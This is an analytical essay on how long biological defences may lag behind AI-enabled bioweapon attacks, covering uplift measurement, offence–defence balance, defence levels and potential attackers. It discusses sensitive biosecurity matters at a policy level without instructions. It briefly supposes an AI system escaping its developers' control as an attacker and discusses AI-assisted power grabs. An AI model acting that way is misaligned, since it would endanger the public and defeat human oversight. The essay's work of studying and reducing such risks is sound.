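# How long biological defences may lag behind AI-enabled attacks

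## What is being compared, and why the order of arrival matters

Biosecurity is the work of preventing and containing outbreaks of dangerous disease, whether they begin in nature, in a laboratory accident or with a deliberate release. AI systems that help scientists design drugs and troubleshoot experiments may also help people who want to start an epidemic. Defences such as good masks for everyone, clean indoor air, fast vaccines and surveillance that spots unfamiliar diseases early would blunt such an epidemic, but no country yet has all of them in wide use. If AI makes catastrophic biological attacks feasible for more actors before effective defences are widely in place, there will be some years of unusual danger in between, called the transition period.

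### What counts as a catastrophe

Recorded acts of bioterrorism have typically caused a handful of casualties at most (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, 2017). The concern during the transition period is with far larger events, which specialists call global catastrophic biological risks. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in *Center for Health Security publishes first working definition* (2017), described these as events in which biological agents, of natural, accidental or deliberate origin, could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and companies together could not control.

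The last condition makes the category depend on the state of the defences as well as on the disease, so an outbreak that overwhelms a country without masks or tests might be manageable in one that has both. Palmer, Tiu and colleagues, in *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, drew the same lesson from the H1N1 influenza of 2009, which health authorities failed to contain partly because vaccine delivery was poor. They also objected to the word "sudden", since several smaller events in sequence could add up to a catastrophe, and to counting only deaths, since a disease that disables people for years might do more damage than one that kills.

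Analysts who need a numerical threshold still have to choose one. Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely set theirs at 100 million deaths and treated human extinction as a separate, rarer category. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Yassif, Korol and Kane (2023) gave no death toll and instead asked whether an event could severely damage civilisation and perhaps jeopardise its long-term survival. These differences matter when people estimate probabilities, because a forecast of extinction and a forecast of 100 million deaths can give very different probabilities and both be right.

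### Uplift, and the two sorts of protection

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's chance of success from using AI rather than other available help, so measured uplift depends on the comparison as well as the AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compared people who had an AI reasoning model with a control group that had only the internet. This is a sensible baseline because someone without AI can still use a search engine. The study took place in a laboratory because people untrained in biology are often held back more by a lack of skill than a lack of knowledge. An AI system that answers written questions very well may therefore help them little with laboratory work.

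One way to express uplift is as a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) concerns a different field, but its formula carries over:

uplift = (expected probability of success with AI) ÷ (expected probability of success without it)

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also gave a ratio in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), writing that by mid-2025 models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. The size of the danger also depends on the chance of success without the models. Tripling a chance of one in 10,000 gives three in 10,000, while tripling a chance of one in ten gives nearly one in three.

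*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier uplift studies found no effect or small effects that were generally not statistically significant, which gives some basis for this caution. The report adds that those studies had small samples and became outdated quickly as models improved, so they offer little reassurance about current systems.

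The most familiar protections against a disease are medical countermeasures: vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, defines the term in roughly this way. *Medical Countermeasures (MCMs)*, a fact sheet from the FDA, the US drug regulator, also includes gloves and other protective equipment. The narrower definition is more useful for estimating dates, because masks and vaccines reach the public by such different routes.

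Masks and air filters are pathogen-agnostic defences, meaning they work without anyone knowing which organism is spreading. A filter that stops particles of a given size stops them whatever they carry, so a government can buy filters years before an attack. But it can stockpile vaccines only for diseases it has already anticipated. Scientists cannot design a matching vaccine for a new disease until they know what is spreading, which usually means having its genetic sequence.

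Two delays are easy to confuse. The first runs within an outbreak, from the day someone detects the disease to the day a vaccine reaches people. The Centre for Future Generations' *Reinforcing biosecurity* cites an international goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days of detection, and proposes respirators, germ-killing ultraviolet light and disinfecting vapours to limit transmission in the meantime. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the co-author of the 2017 paper, described a similar sequence in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Speaking as head of biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, he called his whole programme of masks, protected buildings and detection a plan to buy time for medicine. The second delay is the transition period, which lasts years. A society that can get through the first delay without disaster has, for practical purposes, reached the end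 of the second.

### Why protection tends to arrive late

Attack and defence may well improve together in the laboratory, since AI speeds up biology for everyone, but still reach the world at different times because defenders have more steps left after the discovery. An attacker can stop at something that works once, whereas a company with a promising vaccine still has to test it, win approval, manufacture it and get it to clinics, and then people have to agree to take it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper on AI and national security, gives this as the reason why defences against engineered pathogens would lag behind new threats.

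*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who identified five broad differences between attack and defence in biology and judged that four favour the attacker. One is speed, because a pathogen multiplies exponentially after release, while drugs and vaccines move slowly through the stages just described. Amodei emphasises organisation, because biological agents spread on their own, but detection, vaccination and treatment require very large numbers of people to act together at short notice.

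AI shortens some steps in this sequence much more than others. It can help find a vaccine candidate, and perhaps help plan the trials, but it does less to get a factory built. A new model can reach its users on the day a company releases it, whereas a respirator has to be manufactured, shipped and worn correctly. Each of these stages has gone wrong before. During COVID-19, the US national stockpile held too few masks to cover essential workers, Snyder-Beattie noted, and many people who had masks wore them below the nose.

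People often add that an attacker needs to succeed only once, which is true across many attempts. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, produce at least one success about 63% of the time. Amodei makes the same point about motive, writing that the wish to kill as many people as possible may be extremely rare but "only has to materialize once". Within a single attempt, though, the defender has the advantage, because blocking any one step stops the attack. Snyder-Beattie pointed out that an attacker with written instructions still needs physical things that are hard to get, and Amodei concedes that months of careful work would demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have.

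So the slogan holds only to the extent that attempts are numerous and each has a real chance of success. Uplift could increase both, by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried and by improving the odds of those who would have. A widely deployed defence lowers every attempt's chance of success, which is the main reason to have it in place before the number of attempts grows.

### Three meanings of the offence–defence balance

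The phrase "offence–defence balance" comes from strategic and military studies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that it refers there to the relative investment each side needs to win. People in biosecurity use it more loosely, and many call biology "offence-dominant" as though that were a single claim, but Snyder-Beattie distinguished three claims within it.

The simplest comparison is of relative cost. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the United States spent well over $1 billion on well over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, enough for its whole population. Snyder-Beattie compared this with an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend and calculated a ratio of about 10,000 to 1 in the attacker's favour, or 1,000 to 1 if the attacker is allowed ten times the budget to overcome obstacles. He could think of no other area of national security with a similar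 ratio.

The figure is striking but rough. It compares the price of protecting a whole country with the price of making one agent, and leaves out the cost of failed attempts and the other costs of a successful attack. It also depends on the choice of defence. A vaccine stockpile covers one disease, so defenders who rely on vaccines must pay again for the next threat, while a stock of masks covers them all. Defence can also be affordable even when the ratio is bad. A single payment of $1 billion or so is modest next to the $10 billion or so that the United States spends on missile defence each year, by Snyder-Beattie's count.

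A separate question is whether a defender willing to spend whatever it takes can succeed at all. Against nuclear weapons, at least before missile defence, this was close to impossible. Snyder-Beattie thinks biology is different because microbes cannot get through walls or good filters, and heat, ultraviolet light and ordinary disinfectants destroy them. He expects some of these measures to be surprisingly cheap, but he presents them as a way to hold out until medicine catches up.

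His remaining sense of the phrase comes from a thought experiment in which one person is in a box and both attacker and defender can release any biological or chemical agent into it. Snyder-Beattie says the defender probably cannot keep that person alive. But people do not all live in one box. If ten people are in ten connected boxes and the attacker infects the first, the defender can build a wall and save most of the others, even if the first person cannot be saved.

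On his account, the attacker wins on cost and inside a single body, while the defender can win in a population that can use distance and barriers. This partly explains why well-informed people seem to disagree more than they do. Amodei tells his readers to keep their expectations of defence limited, but his argument is about the speed of a response that begins after a release. Snyder-Beattie is more hopeful because of measures a government could prepare beforehand. The crux between them is whether anyone will have the barriers ready in time. For medicine alone, Snyder-Beattie makes no firm claim and only hopes that the balance will eventually favour the defender.

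A harder objection is that there is no single balance between attack and defence. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, an essay that draws on nearly fifty years of military literature, defines the balance as the attacker's cost divided by the defender's, for one attacker, one defender and one goal. (This inverts Snyder-Beattie's ratio, so his 1,000 to 1 becomes 1 to 1,000.) In the essay's invented example, a country that wants half of its neighbour's territory must spend three times as much as the neighbour spends on defence. If it wants all the territory, the two costs are equal, because the neighbour's small population cannot cover the whole country. The attacker's goal matters for disease too. A national stock of masks might defeat an attempt to kill most of a population but do very little against someone who would settle for a few hundred casualties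 and a panic. A claim that defence has caught up therefore means little without a specified attacker and goal.

### The time of perils

Putting dates on the transition period makes sense only if it ends. The researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2020 that it can end, because cheap genetic sequencing, physical barriers and sterilisation could eventually let societies contain any new outbreak immediately. He concluded that biological risk might be a limited "time of perils", a phrase he connected with the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that preventing extinction is most valuable when a limited period of high risk leads to a stable period of low risk.

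The total risk of a catastrophic attack depends heavily on whether the dangerous period ends. Suppose the annual risk, meaning the probability of a catastrophic attack in a given year, is 0.05%, a figure Shulman used as an illustration. If it stays at that level forever, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 39% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 10,000 years. If it falls to almost nothing after 30 years, the total chance is about 1.5%.

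Shulman also saw that defences could arrive first. If societies deploy robust countermeasures quickly enough, there may be no time of perils for biology. This is one reason he preferred barriers and sequencing to research that requires understanding possible attacks in detail. Such research can help attackers as well as defenders, and a project with a 60% chance of doing some amount of good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm is worth only a fifth of its apparent benefit.

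He thought that humanity would probably pass safely through some years or decades of vulnerability, because war between states with weapons of mass destruction is rare and terrorists have difficulty inventing and using such weapons. AI uplift would weaken the second reason. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had warned in 2017 that if the cost and expertise needed for biological weapons fall far enough, the world might enter a phase in which offence dominates defence.

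When does the period start, when does it end, and how much risk falls in between? If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the annual risks in each of its n years, and each year's risk is independent of the others, the total is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the period lasts five years and the annual risk rises from 0.2% to 1% in equal steps as capable AI spreads to more people. The total risk is about 3%. Finishing the defences a year early removes the year with the highest risk and lowers the total to about 2%. Restrictions on access to AI reduce the total by the same amount if they delay the whole rise by a year. But if they block just the first year's risk, and the risk then jumps to the level it would have reached without them, the total falls only to about 2.8%.

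## Deciding what counts as being defended

To add up the risk over the transition period, someone has to decide when the period ends, which depends on how much protection counts as enough. A country might learn to keep its water and electricity running through a severe epidemic years before it could stop one from spreading. It might then be able to stop most epidemics for decades without ever being sure it could stop the worst ones.

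Defensive robustness, meaning how well a society withstands a biological attack, can be divided into three levels. At the lowest, continuity, essential services keep running. At the next, containment, outbreaks happen but stay small. At the highest, the risk of a catastrophe stays near zero year after year.

### Keeping essential services running

In *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023), most of them based at MIT, judged that no country could count even on continuity. They concluded that the loss of essential workers would turn an epidemic into the collapse of a society. A lockdown works only while food, water, power and policing continue, and the people who provide them cannot stay at home. If too many of them die, fall ill or refuse to work, some households run out of supplies. People then go out to look for food and spread the disease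 further, and more workers drop out. Snyder-Beattie compared civilisation to a bicycle that needs momentum, because it would be very hard to rebuild after a collapse.

Gopal and colleagues described two kinds of pandemic that could start this spiral. A "Wildfire" pandemic is caused by a visible, highly lethal disease that spreads through the air. To meet their threshold, the disease must kill more than 20% of known cases and have a basic reproduction number (R₀, the reproduction number in a population with no immunity that is taking no precautions) above 5.5. They chose 5.5 because a Wildfire disease has to reach essential workers even when everybody else is at home and the workers have changed their routines to avoid each other. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus plausibly spread that easily, and they estimated its R₀ at between 4 and 5.5. The 20% figure is less well supported, since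 they acknowledge that nobody knows how lethal a disease must be to frighten enough workers away.

Fear could cause the collapse even where the real risk of infection was low. Someone who expects to carry a deadly virus home to their children has good reason not to go to work, even if the number of cases is falling. So protective equipment has to work, and the people wearing it have to believe that it does.

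In a "Stealth" pandemic, the disease causes mild symptoms or none while it spreads through most of humanity, and the serious harm comes years later. There is no historical example. A Stealth disease would not need to spread as easily as a Wildfire disease to reach most people, because people who do not know about an epidemic take no precautions. By the time anyone fell seriously ill, most essential workers might already be infected, and whether society kept functioning would depend on researchers finding a treatment in time.

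Gopal and colleagues sort workers by how soon their absence would be felt. "Primary essential" workers supply food, water, power and law enforcement, or make more protective equipment. "Secondary essential" workers make parts and carry out repairs, which become critical within weeks or months as stocks run down. Health and social care workers form a separate "life-saving" group, because many patients would die without them but society would not break down. If protective equipment ran short, Gopal and colleagues would therefore give it to power-station staff and mechanics before nurses. This order is uncomfortable, but it follows from the goal of keeping society running.

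The equipment has to be comfortable enough to wear every day for months, and nearly everyone should be able to use it without a fitting session. Governments also need up-to-date lists of who the workers are and where they live, and delivery contracts signed in advance. Gopal and colleagues assume that most international trade would stop, so each country would need its own factories and stocks of materials. Planning can reduce the number of workers who need equipment. Gopal and colleagues estimate that a worker who never shares a room with anyone, and never enters a room within four to six hours of someone leaving it, should need none.

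A government could test much of this in advance. It could ask every water company how few people can run its system and for how long, deliver equipment to a sample of workers at short notice, and have a power station's staff wear it for a month. It could not easily test whether people would turn up during a real epidemic, and a survey taken in a calm year would be a poor guide. The first open question Gopal and colleagues list is how likely essential workers are to risk their lives to keep society going.

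A country could also be ready for Wildfire and fail against Stealth, because stockpiled equipment is useless if nobody knows it is needed. For Stealth, Gopal and colleagues add a system that sequences genetic material in wastewater from aircraft and travel hubs and flags any fragment that is rapidly becoming more common. They also want governments to recruit respected scientists in advance to vouch for the warning. They expect elected leaders to be among the least likely to act on it, since nobody would be in hospital yet and the harm might come after those leaders had left office.

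Continuity is compatible with an enormous death toll. Suppose that a disease kills 20% of the people it infects, and that 10% of the world's population (an invented figure) catches it before lockdowns take hold. About 160 million people would die, well above Millett and Snyder-Beattie's threshold of 100 million for a catastrophe, even if the water supply never failed anywhere.

### Containing outbreaks

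To contain an outbreak, a society has to push the reproduction number below 1 and hold it there. The share of transmission that it must block is

1 − 1/R₀.

To stop an outbreak from growing, defences must cut transmission by 64% for the original COVID-19 virus, which had an R₀ of about 2.8, and by 82% for a disease at the Wildfire threshold of 5.5. Gopal and colleagues cite estimates that the usual measures of the COVID years, such as distancing and masks, cut transmission by 62% to 77%. The low end of that range falls just short of what the original virus required, and the high end exceeds it. Against a Wildfire disease, even a 77% cut would leave a reproduction number of about 1.3, so the outbreak would keep growing.

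China's experience fits this arithmetic. One model they cite put Omicron's reproduction number there at about 1.6 in November 2022, while the "zero-COVID" controls were still in force, and at about 3.1 after the government lifted them. Some of the harshest controls in the world roughly halved the spread, but the outbreak still grew.

People might try harder to stop a deadlier pandemic. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Snyder-Beattie argued that COVID-19 was deadly enough to kill many people but perhaps not deadly enough to make them do whatever it took to stop it. SARS, an earlier and much deadlier coronavirus, prompted a stronger response, and places such as South Korea contained it. This is a reason for hope in a Wildfire pandemic but not in a Stealth one, where there would be no visible deaths to motivate anyone and where Gopal and colleagues expect a substantial part of the population to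 treat the alarm as a conspiracy.

Containment therefore needs more than the COVID-era measures: earlier detection, tests for everyone who may have been exposed, support for people who isolate, and clean air or good masks wherever people still meet. Gaps in coverage can greatly weaken these measures. In the 1940s, ultraviolet lamps in schools helped to suppress tuberculosis, and possibly chickenpox, but they worked much less well where children travelled on buses without lamps. Similarly, a disease that a well-prepared country could stop may spread freely in poorer ones and evolve there until it is contagious enough to overcome the prepared country's defences. The date when one rich country can contain a disease is therefore no guide to when the world can, and even that country may not be able to contain it for long.

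Countries can test this level of defence against everyday infections, without waiting for an attack. Gopal and colleagues note that social distancing helped to nearly stop the spread of influenza and the other common human viruses during COVID-19. If a country could do the same in an ordinary winter, without closing anything, that would be considerable evidence that its defences work. But influenza spreads much less easily than a Wildfire disease would. Stopping chickenpox among unvaccinated children with clean air alone would be much more convincing, since one estimate puts its R₀ at about 7.

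Even that would not test defences against a pathogen that replicates and persists in the environment. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), considers how the United States could become resilient to such a pathogen in its "saturating" scenario. Its other two scenarios, "fast" and "silent", resemble Wildfire and Stealth. In the saturating scenario, people would catch the disease from their surroundings as well as from each other, so pushing the reproduction number between people below 1 would not end it. Snyder-Beattie estimated that in one scenario of this kind, the entire US output of antibiotics, including those for farm animals, could protect only about 10% of the US population, because everyone would have to take them continuously.

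### Bringing the risk near zero

A society that contains nearly every outbreak can still face a serious annual risk. If there are two deliberate outbreaks a year and one in 50 escapes control, the chance of at least one escaping is about 4% a year and about 33% over a decade. Getting the risk near zero requires much more reliable containment or far fewer attempts, and good defences may help with both. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) says that an August 2026 RAND report described public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. This is deterrence by denial: people are less likely to attempt an attack that they expect to fail.

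*Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (Shulman, 2020) gives the fullest picture of near-zero risk. Its argument starts with genetic sequencing, which can detect any organism in a sample, including previously unknown ones, and whose price had been falling exponentially. If the fall continued, monitoring could eventually extend from a city's sewage to single buildings, for example by testing the water that condenses in their air-conditioning. Shulman guessed that many nations would have enough sequencing capacity by 2050. He added that engineers would still have to automate sample preparation and that public health agencies would have to act on the alarms.

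Once the authorities know who is infected, they can isolate those people and their contacts and leave everyone else alone. Shulman's example was the Italian town of Vò, which tested all its residents for COVID-19 and found 3% infected at first, 0.3% ten days later, and then none. He also argued that if isolation measures cost a country more than 10% of its output over a year, it is worth spending 10% of output on tests that would end the epidemic. Vò is encouraging but weak evidence, since it was one small town dealing with the original, less contagious virus.

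Some infections would get past the testing, so Shulman added physical barriers. He based them on biosafety level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous organisms in sealed suits, behind filters and sterilising equipment. By his figures, such laboratories have about one accident per several hundred worker-years, and more investment could lower that rate. Homes and workplaces would use similar protections to keep organisms out rather than in.

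Shulman put the cost of a level 4 laboratory at $700 to $1,200 per square foot and compared this with the median home in San Francisco, which sold for nearly $1,000 per square foot. The comparison makes the idea look more affordable than it is. At $1,000 per square foot, even 100 square feet per person, his figure for housing in India, would cost more than $30 trillion for the population of the United States, excluding workplaces and farms. Shulman expected mass production to cut the price severalfold, and lower-priority areas could use suits and remote control instead. He still thought that a rich country with years of warning would need a mobilisation on the scale of the Second World War, and that no country would attempt one in response to a speculative risk.

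Robots and greater wealth close this gap in the argument. Robots controlled by AI or remote human operators could do the jobs that need a physical presence, with no risk of infection, and could speed up production in an emergency. Shulman also thought that advanced AI and robotics might raise total wealth by orders of magnitude, at which point people might pay for sealed buildings just to have cleaner air. A growing threat would also push governments to spend more on protection. His argument depends mostly on this step, which makes his end state very hard to date because the economic transformation it requires has not happened.

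Finally, Shulman argued that these defences carry little dual-use risk, meaning that they give attackers little help. This is less obvious for sequencing, but pathogens have such small genomes that a secret weapons programme would probably already have all the sequencing it needed. He made an exception for better protective equipment, because it makes laboratory accidents less likely, and fear of accidents is one thing that discourages states from working on biological weapons. The Course Correct describes a related problem, in which an imaginary country stockpiles contagious weapons but never uses them for fear of infecting its own people. When a neighbour builds impenetrable walls against invasion, the disease is less likely to come back across the border, so the country is less afraid to use its weapons.

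Waiting is a poor way to show that the risk is near zero. Thirty years without a catastrophe would rule out, at 95% confidence, only annual risks above about 10%, and ruling out an annual risk of 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one. The alternative is to test each defence separately and multiply the failure rates. If monitoring misses one outbreak in 100, barriers fail to stop one in 100, and the two failures are independent, then one in 10,000 gets past both. But a long power cut could stop the sequencing machines and the ventilation at the same time, so testers would have to look for shared causes of failure before relying on that figure.

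### Can defence win in the long run?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang do not share Shulman's optimism. They say attackers hold a strong advantage in biology and note that many viruses still have no cure. They compare the problem to the Strategic Defense Initiative, a Cold War programme to intercept nuclear missiles, which cost the United States a great deal and never produced an impermeable shield. They conclude that governments must restrict access to AI systems that can engineer weapons of mass destruction.

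Their point about cures is correct, but Shulman's end state does not rely on medicine. The missile comparison is weaker. A missile shield has to be almost perfect because one nuclear warhead can destroy a city, whereas masks can let some infections through and still end an epidemic, provided that each infected person infects fewer than one other on average.

Amodei's position is closer to Shulman's than it looks. He thinks it "conceivable" that future technology could shift the balance towards defence, and until then he regards safeguards that prevent attacks as the main protection. The asymmetry he sees concerns responses organised after a release, so it matters less for barriers already in place, although someone still has to distribute masks and persuade people to wear them.

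RAND's analysis, as summarised in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, identifies difficulties for defenders besides speed and cost. An attacker can choose any one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, while defenders have to prepare for all of them and keep paying indefinitely. Attackers can also try again after failing, but a single failure of defence could be disastrous. The defenders' only advantage is better access to money, tools and knowledge, and cheaper biotechnology may erode it.

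With pathogen-agnostic defences such as air filters, it hardly matters which pathogen an attacker uses. Attackers can still keep trying, but a single failure of these defences is much less likely to become a global catastrophe if society can keep its services running.

Snyder-Beattie's point about walls and distance matters here, because an attacker who succeeds in one place has not succeeded everywhere. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on countering biological catastrophes, adds a reason to think that air is the main route left to close. Lungs have a large surface area and nobody can stop breathing for long, whereas water, food and surfaces are easier to sterilise. Respiratory diseases still cause pandemics in wealthy countries, while public health measures there have eliminated or drastically reduced water-borne disease. Water is an encouraging precedent because cities treat all of it without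 first identifying the organisms in it.

The precedent is less helpful in the saturating scenario, because separate rooms protect people from each other but not from something that is already everywhere outside. Snyder-Beattie thinks a good respirator might help even then, but mainly by allowing time for more sophisticated countermeasures. That supports continuity and perhaps containment. Only Shulman claims that barriers could bring the risk close to zero permanently.

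Both sides could be right about different periods. In the simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, growing investment favours the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high. If biology followed the same pattern, the transition would be the period when attackers were gaining an advantage and defenders had not yet spent enough to reverse it. This is a guess, because neither model includes a weapon that multiplies after release. The case that defence can win is fairly strong for diseases that spread from person to person through the air, but unproven for anything that persists in the environment.

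### When a date for one level passes for another

Gopal and colleagues wrote that most of the technologies for a reliable defence already exist and that "surprisingly modest investments" could prepare nations for the worst pandemics, but they were writing mainly about preventing collapse. Shulman claims that the time of perils can end, but ordering enough masks would not end it within a few years, because his end state also needs constant monitoring and, for the worst cases, sealed buildings. His guess of 2050 was for sequencing capacity alone.

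The opposite mistake is to conclude from Amodei's low expectations of defence that stockpiling respirators for the people who run the electricity grid would be pointless. Keeping essential services running is a much easier goal than preventing most of the deaths.

Containment is the most sensible standard for deciding when the transition period has ended. Continuity alone would still allow more than 100 million deaths. Near-zero risk may depend on future wealth, and nobody can say when that will arrive. A forecast of containment should also name the kind of disease and the place. For example, people could check the claim "containment of a fast-spreading disease in rich countries by 2035" more easily than "defences will be ready by 2035", which doesn't specify the disease, the place or the level of protection.

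Mixing up the levels can hide most of the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the annual risk of a catastrophic attack is 1% for the two years until a country reaches continuity, 0.5% for the next five years until it achieves containment, and 0.2% for a further ten years, after which it falls to almost nothing. The total risk over the 17 years is about 6.3%, but someone who assumed the danger ended at continuity would count only 2%.

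## Working out who might attack during the transition

The annual risks in the examples so far are invented. To replace them with estimates, an analyst has to work out who might attack, how often they would try, and how likely an attempt is to become a catastrophe. The frequency of attempts and the chance of catastrophe differ greatly between a cult, a government, a faction planning a coup and an AI system that its developers no longer control. AI also helps some of them more than others, since a cult usually cannot hire the experts that a government can.

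### Terrorist groups and lone attackers

A pandemic would not give most terrorists what they want. A group fighting for territory needs supporters, and a contagious disease would kill them along with everyone else. The exceptions are people who want the world to end. Yassif and colleagues repeat a claim that there were once 3,000 named apocalyptic groups worldwide, and they think it fair to assume that some of these groups would readily cause a global catastrophe given the chance. Their essay appears in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues that the Nuclear Threat Initiative commissioned.

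Suppose the count is right, one group in 1,000 tries to start a pandemic each decade, and one attempt in 100 succeeds. The last two numbers are invented. The world would then face three attempts and a 3% chance of catastrophe per decade. If AI tripled both the number of attempts and their chance of success, the risk would rise to about 24%.

The closest precedent is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with apocalyptic beliefs. It worked on biological weapons from 1990 to 1995 with plenty of money, members trained in science and a religious status that shielded it from the police. Its several attempts at large-scale biological attacks all failed, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people, used a chemical weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, writes in the same collection that the cult failed at every stage of developing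 a biological weapon. She blames a lack of expertise, leaders who interfered in scientific decisions, and the demands of secrecy. Officials and journalists claimed after 2001 that al-Qaeda had tested biological agents, but by her account it never went beyond exploring the idea.

This record is reassuring about the past, but it consists of very few cases, and the cult failed because it lacked skill and organisation, not will or money. A lone attacker has no quarrelling leaders or secretive teams, but must personally have every skill the work requires. An attacker with expert help from a machine would need fewer collaborators and less personal skill, so the record may be a poor guide to the future.

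Yassif and colleagues conclude that it is hard to change the incentives of people who want the outcome everyone else fears, so governments should concentrate on limiting what those people can do.

### States

Governments have far more money and staff, and many have tried to develop biological weapons. A peer-reviewed study that Bertherat and colleagues cite examined the 44 countries suspected of doing so since 1915. It concluded that 23 had, or probably had, a programme at some point, 18 probably never did, and three only considered it. The historian W. Seth Carus thought most of the programmes were small and unsophisticated, and that only the American and Soviet ones could be compared with nuclear weapons.

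Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of scientists on biological weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and spent perhaps as much as 1% of its defence budget on them. Many of the staff believed they were studying how to prevent disease, while a smaller inner circle used their results for weapons. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the programme ran for about 60 years and cost billions of dollars, but failed at the main task of its last two decades, developing new engineered pathogens. Snyder-Beattie describes several such projects as under way, so they disagree about how far the programme got. The American programme lasted 27 years, cost an estimated $700 million and produced a small arsenal of bombs.

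The most prominent public assessment of current programmes is the US State Department's annual arms control report (2025), which covers China, North Korea, Iran and Russia under the treaty that bans biological weapons. According to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), the report describes North Korea's programme as "dedicated, national-level" and offensive, and dates the country's capabilities to the 1960s or earlier. Snyder-Beattie said the department believes Russia also has an active offensive programme. The wording on China is weaker. The Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance* quotes the 2024 edition as saying that Chinese research has "potential" weapons applications, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the next edition described China's military as using AI in such research.

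These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and it has made serious mistakes before. The United States began its own biological weapons programme in the Second World War partly because it feared a German one, although Hitler had banned the development of such weapons. It invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, which did not exist. It could also miss a real programme, because biological weapons programmes use the same equipment as ordinary medical research and are hard to detect from outside.

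Yassif and colleagues give several reasons why a state might want such weapons. It may suspect that a rival has them, it may hope to carry out an attack that it can deny, or it may want a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons. A programme can also continue because the people who run it want funding.

Blowback, the harm that a weapon does to the side that uses it, counts against all of these. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", as the political scientist Yelena Biberman recounts in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*. She adds that he also hoped to quieten criticism of the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using in Vietnam. Emma Curran and Nir Eyal, two philosophers writing in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's collection, argue that a state that released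 one of the most contagious diseases would probably infect its own citizens and leaders, so using it would be foolish. Rivals who know this will not believe a threat to use the weapon, so it is useless as a deterrent and they have no reason to build their own. Curran and Eyal therefore propose explaining this to every government.

Snyder-Beattie accepts that this is a strong argument but gives two replies. First, a state might keep the weapon for a second strike, after an enemy has devastated it and it has little left to lose. He thinks Soviet planners saw it this way. Second, the Soviet Union did invest heavily in contagious weapons, whether or not that was rational, because the programme had developed its own institutional interests and a culture of inventing the nastiest things possible.

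His second reply matters more for estimating risk, because a state that never intends to use its weapons can still have accidents. Several happened at Soviet weapons tests and facilities, including a test at sea that contaminated a fishing boat. The authorities had to quarantine and vaccinate people when the boat returned to port. The annual risk from states should therefore include accidental releases, use by a government close to defeat, and planned attacks, which are the least likely of the three because of blowback.

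### People and factions seeking power

Someone trying to take over a country, or the world, has different aims from a terrorist and fewer constraints than a government. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and they list "human takeover" among the dangers of such a period. Dictators currently depend on supporters who can abandon them, but a ruler with an army and police force of loyal machines would not. A company at the technological frontier might build such a force from scratch.

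A biological weapon might seem useful to someone trying to seize power. The threat of releasing it could discourage other countries from intervening or force a government to make concessions. An actual outbreak could keep opponents at home and troops in quarantine during the takeover, and provide an excuse for emergency powers.

Blowback makes it a poor tool for all of these purposes. A plotter usually wants to rule a working country, and needs soldiers, officials and engineers who would be as vulnerable as anyone else. The outbreak would also continue after the coup succeeded. Threatening an attack has the same weakness that Curran and Eyal identify for states, since opponents who believe the plotter wants to survive will doubt that the plotter would carry out the threat.

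There is little published argument that someone trying to seize power would use a biological weapon. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss new biological weapons in one part of their paper and seizures of power in another, and the part on seizures of power does not mention biological weapons. The reasons they give for expecting people to use destructive technologies concern rivalry between states. They come closest to linking the two subjects when they note that better surveillance might catch both bioterrorists and coup plotters, but they treat these as different people. On how a coup would work, they refer to work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on whether a small group could use AI to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in detail that AI makes power grabs easier, and more briefly that it makes biological weapons easier to build, but the claim that someone would use such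 a weapon to seize power is an assertion.

It has some historical support. Nathan Paxton, another contributor to *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, cites Gregory Koblentz's research on how the governments of Syria, Iraq and South Africa pursued biological weapons to counter threats inside their own countries. These cases show that rulers have seen a domestic use for such weapons, but the three governments already held power, and a weapon meant for use against internal enemies need not be contagious.

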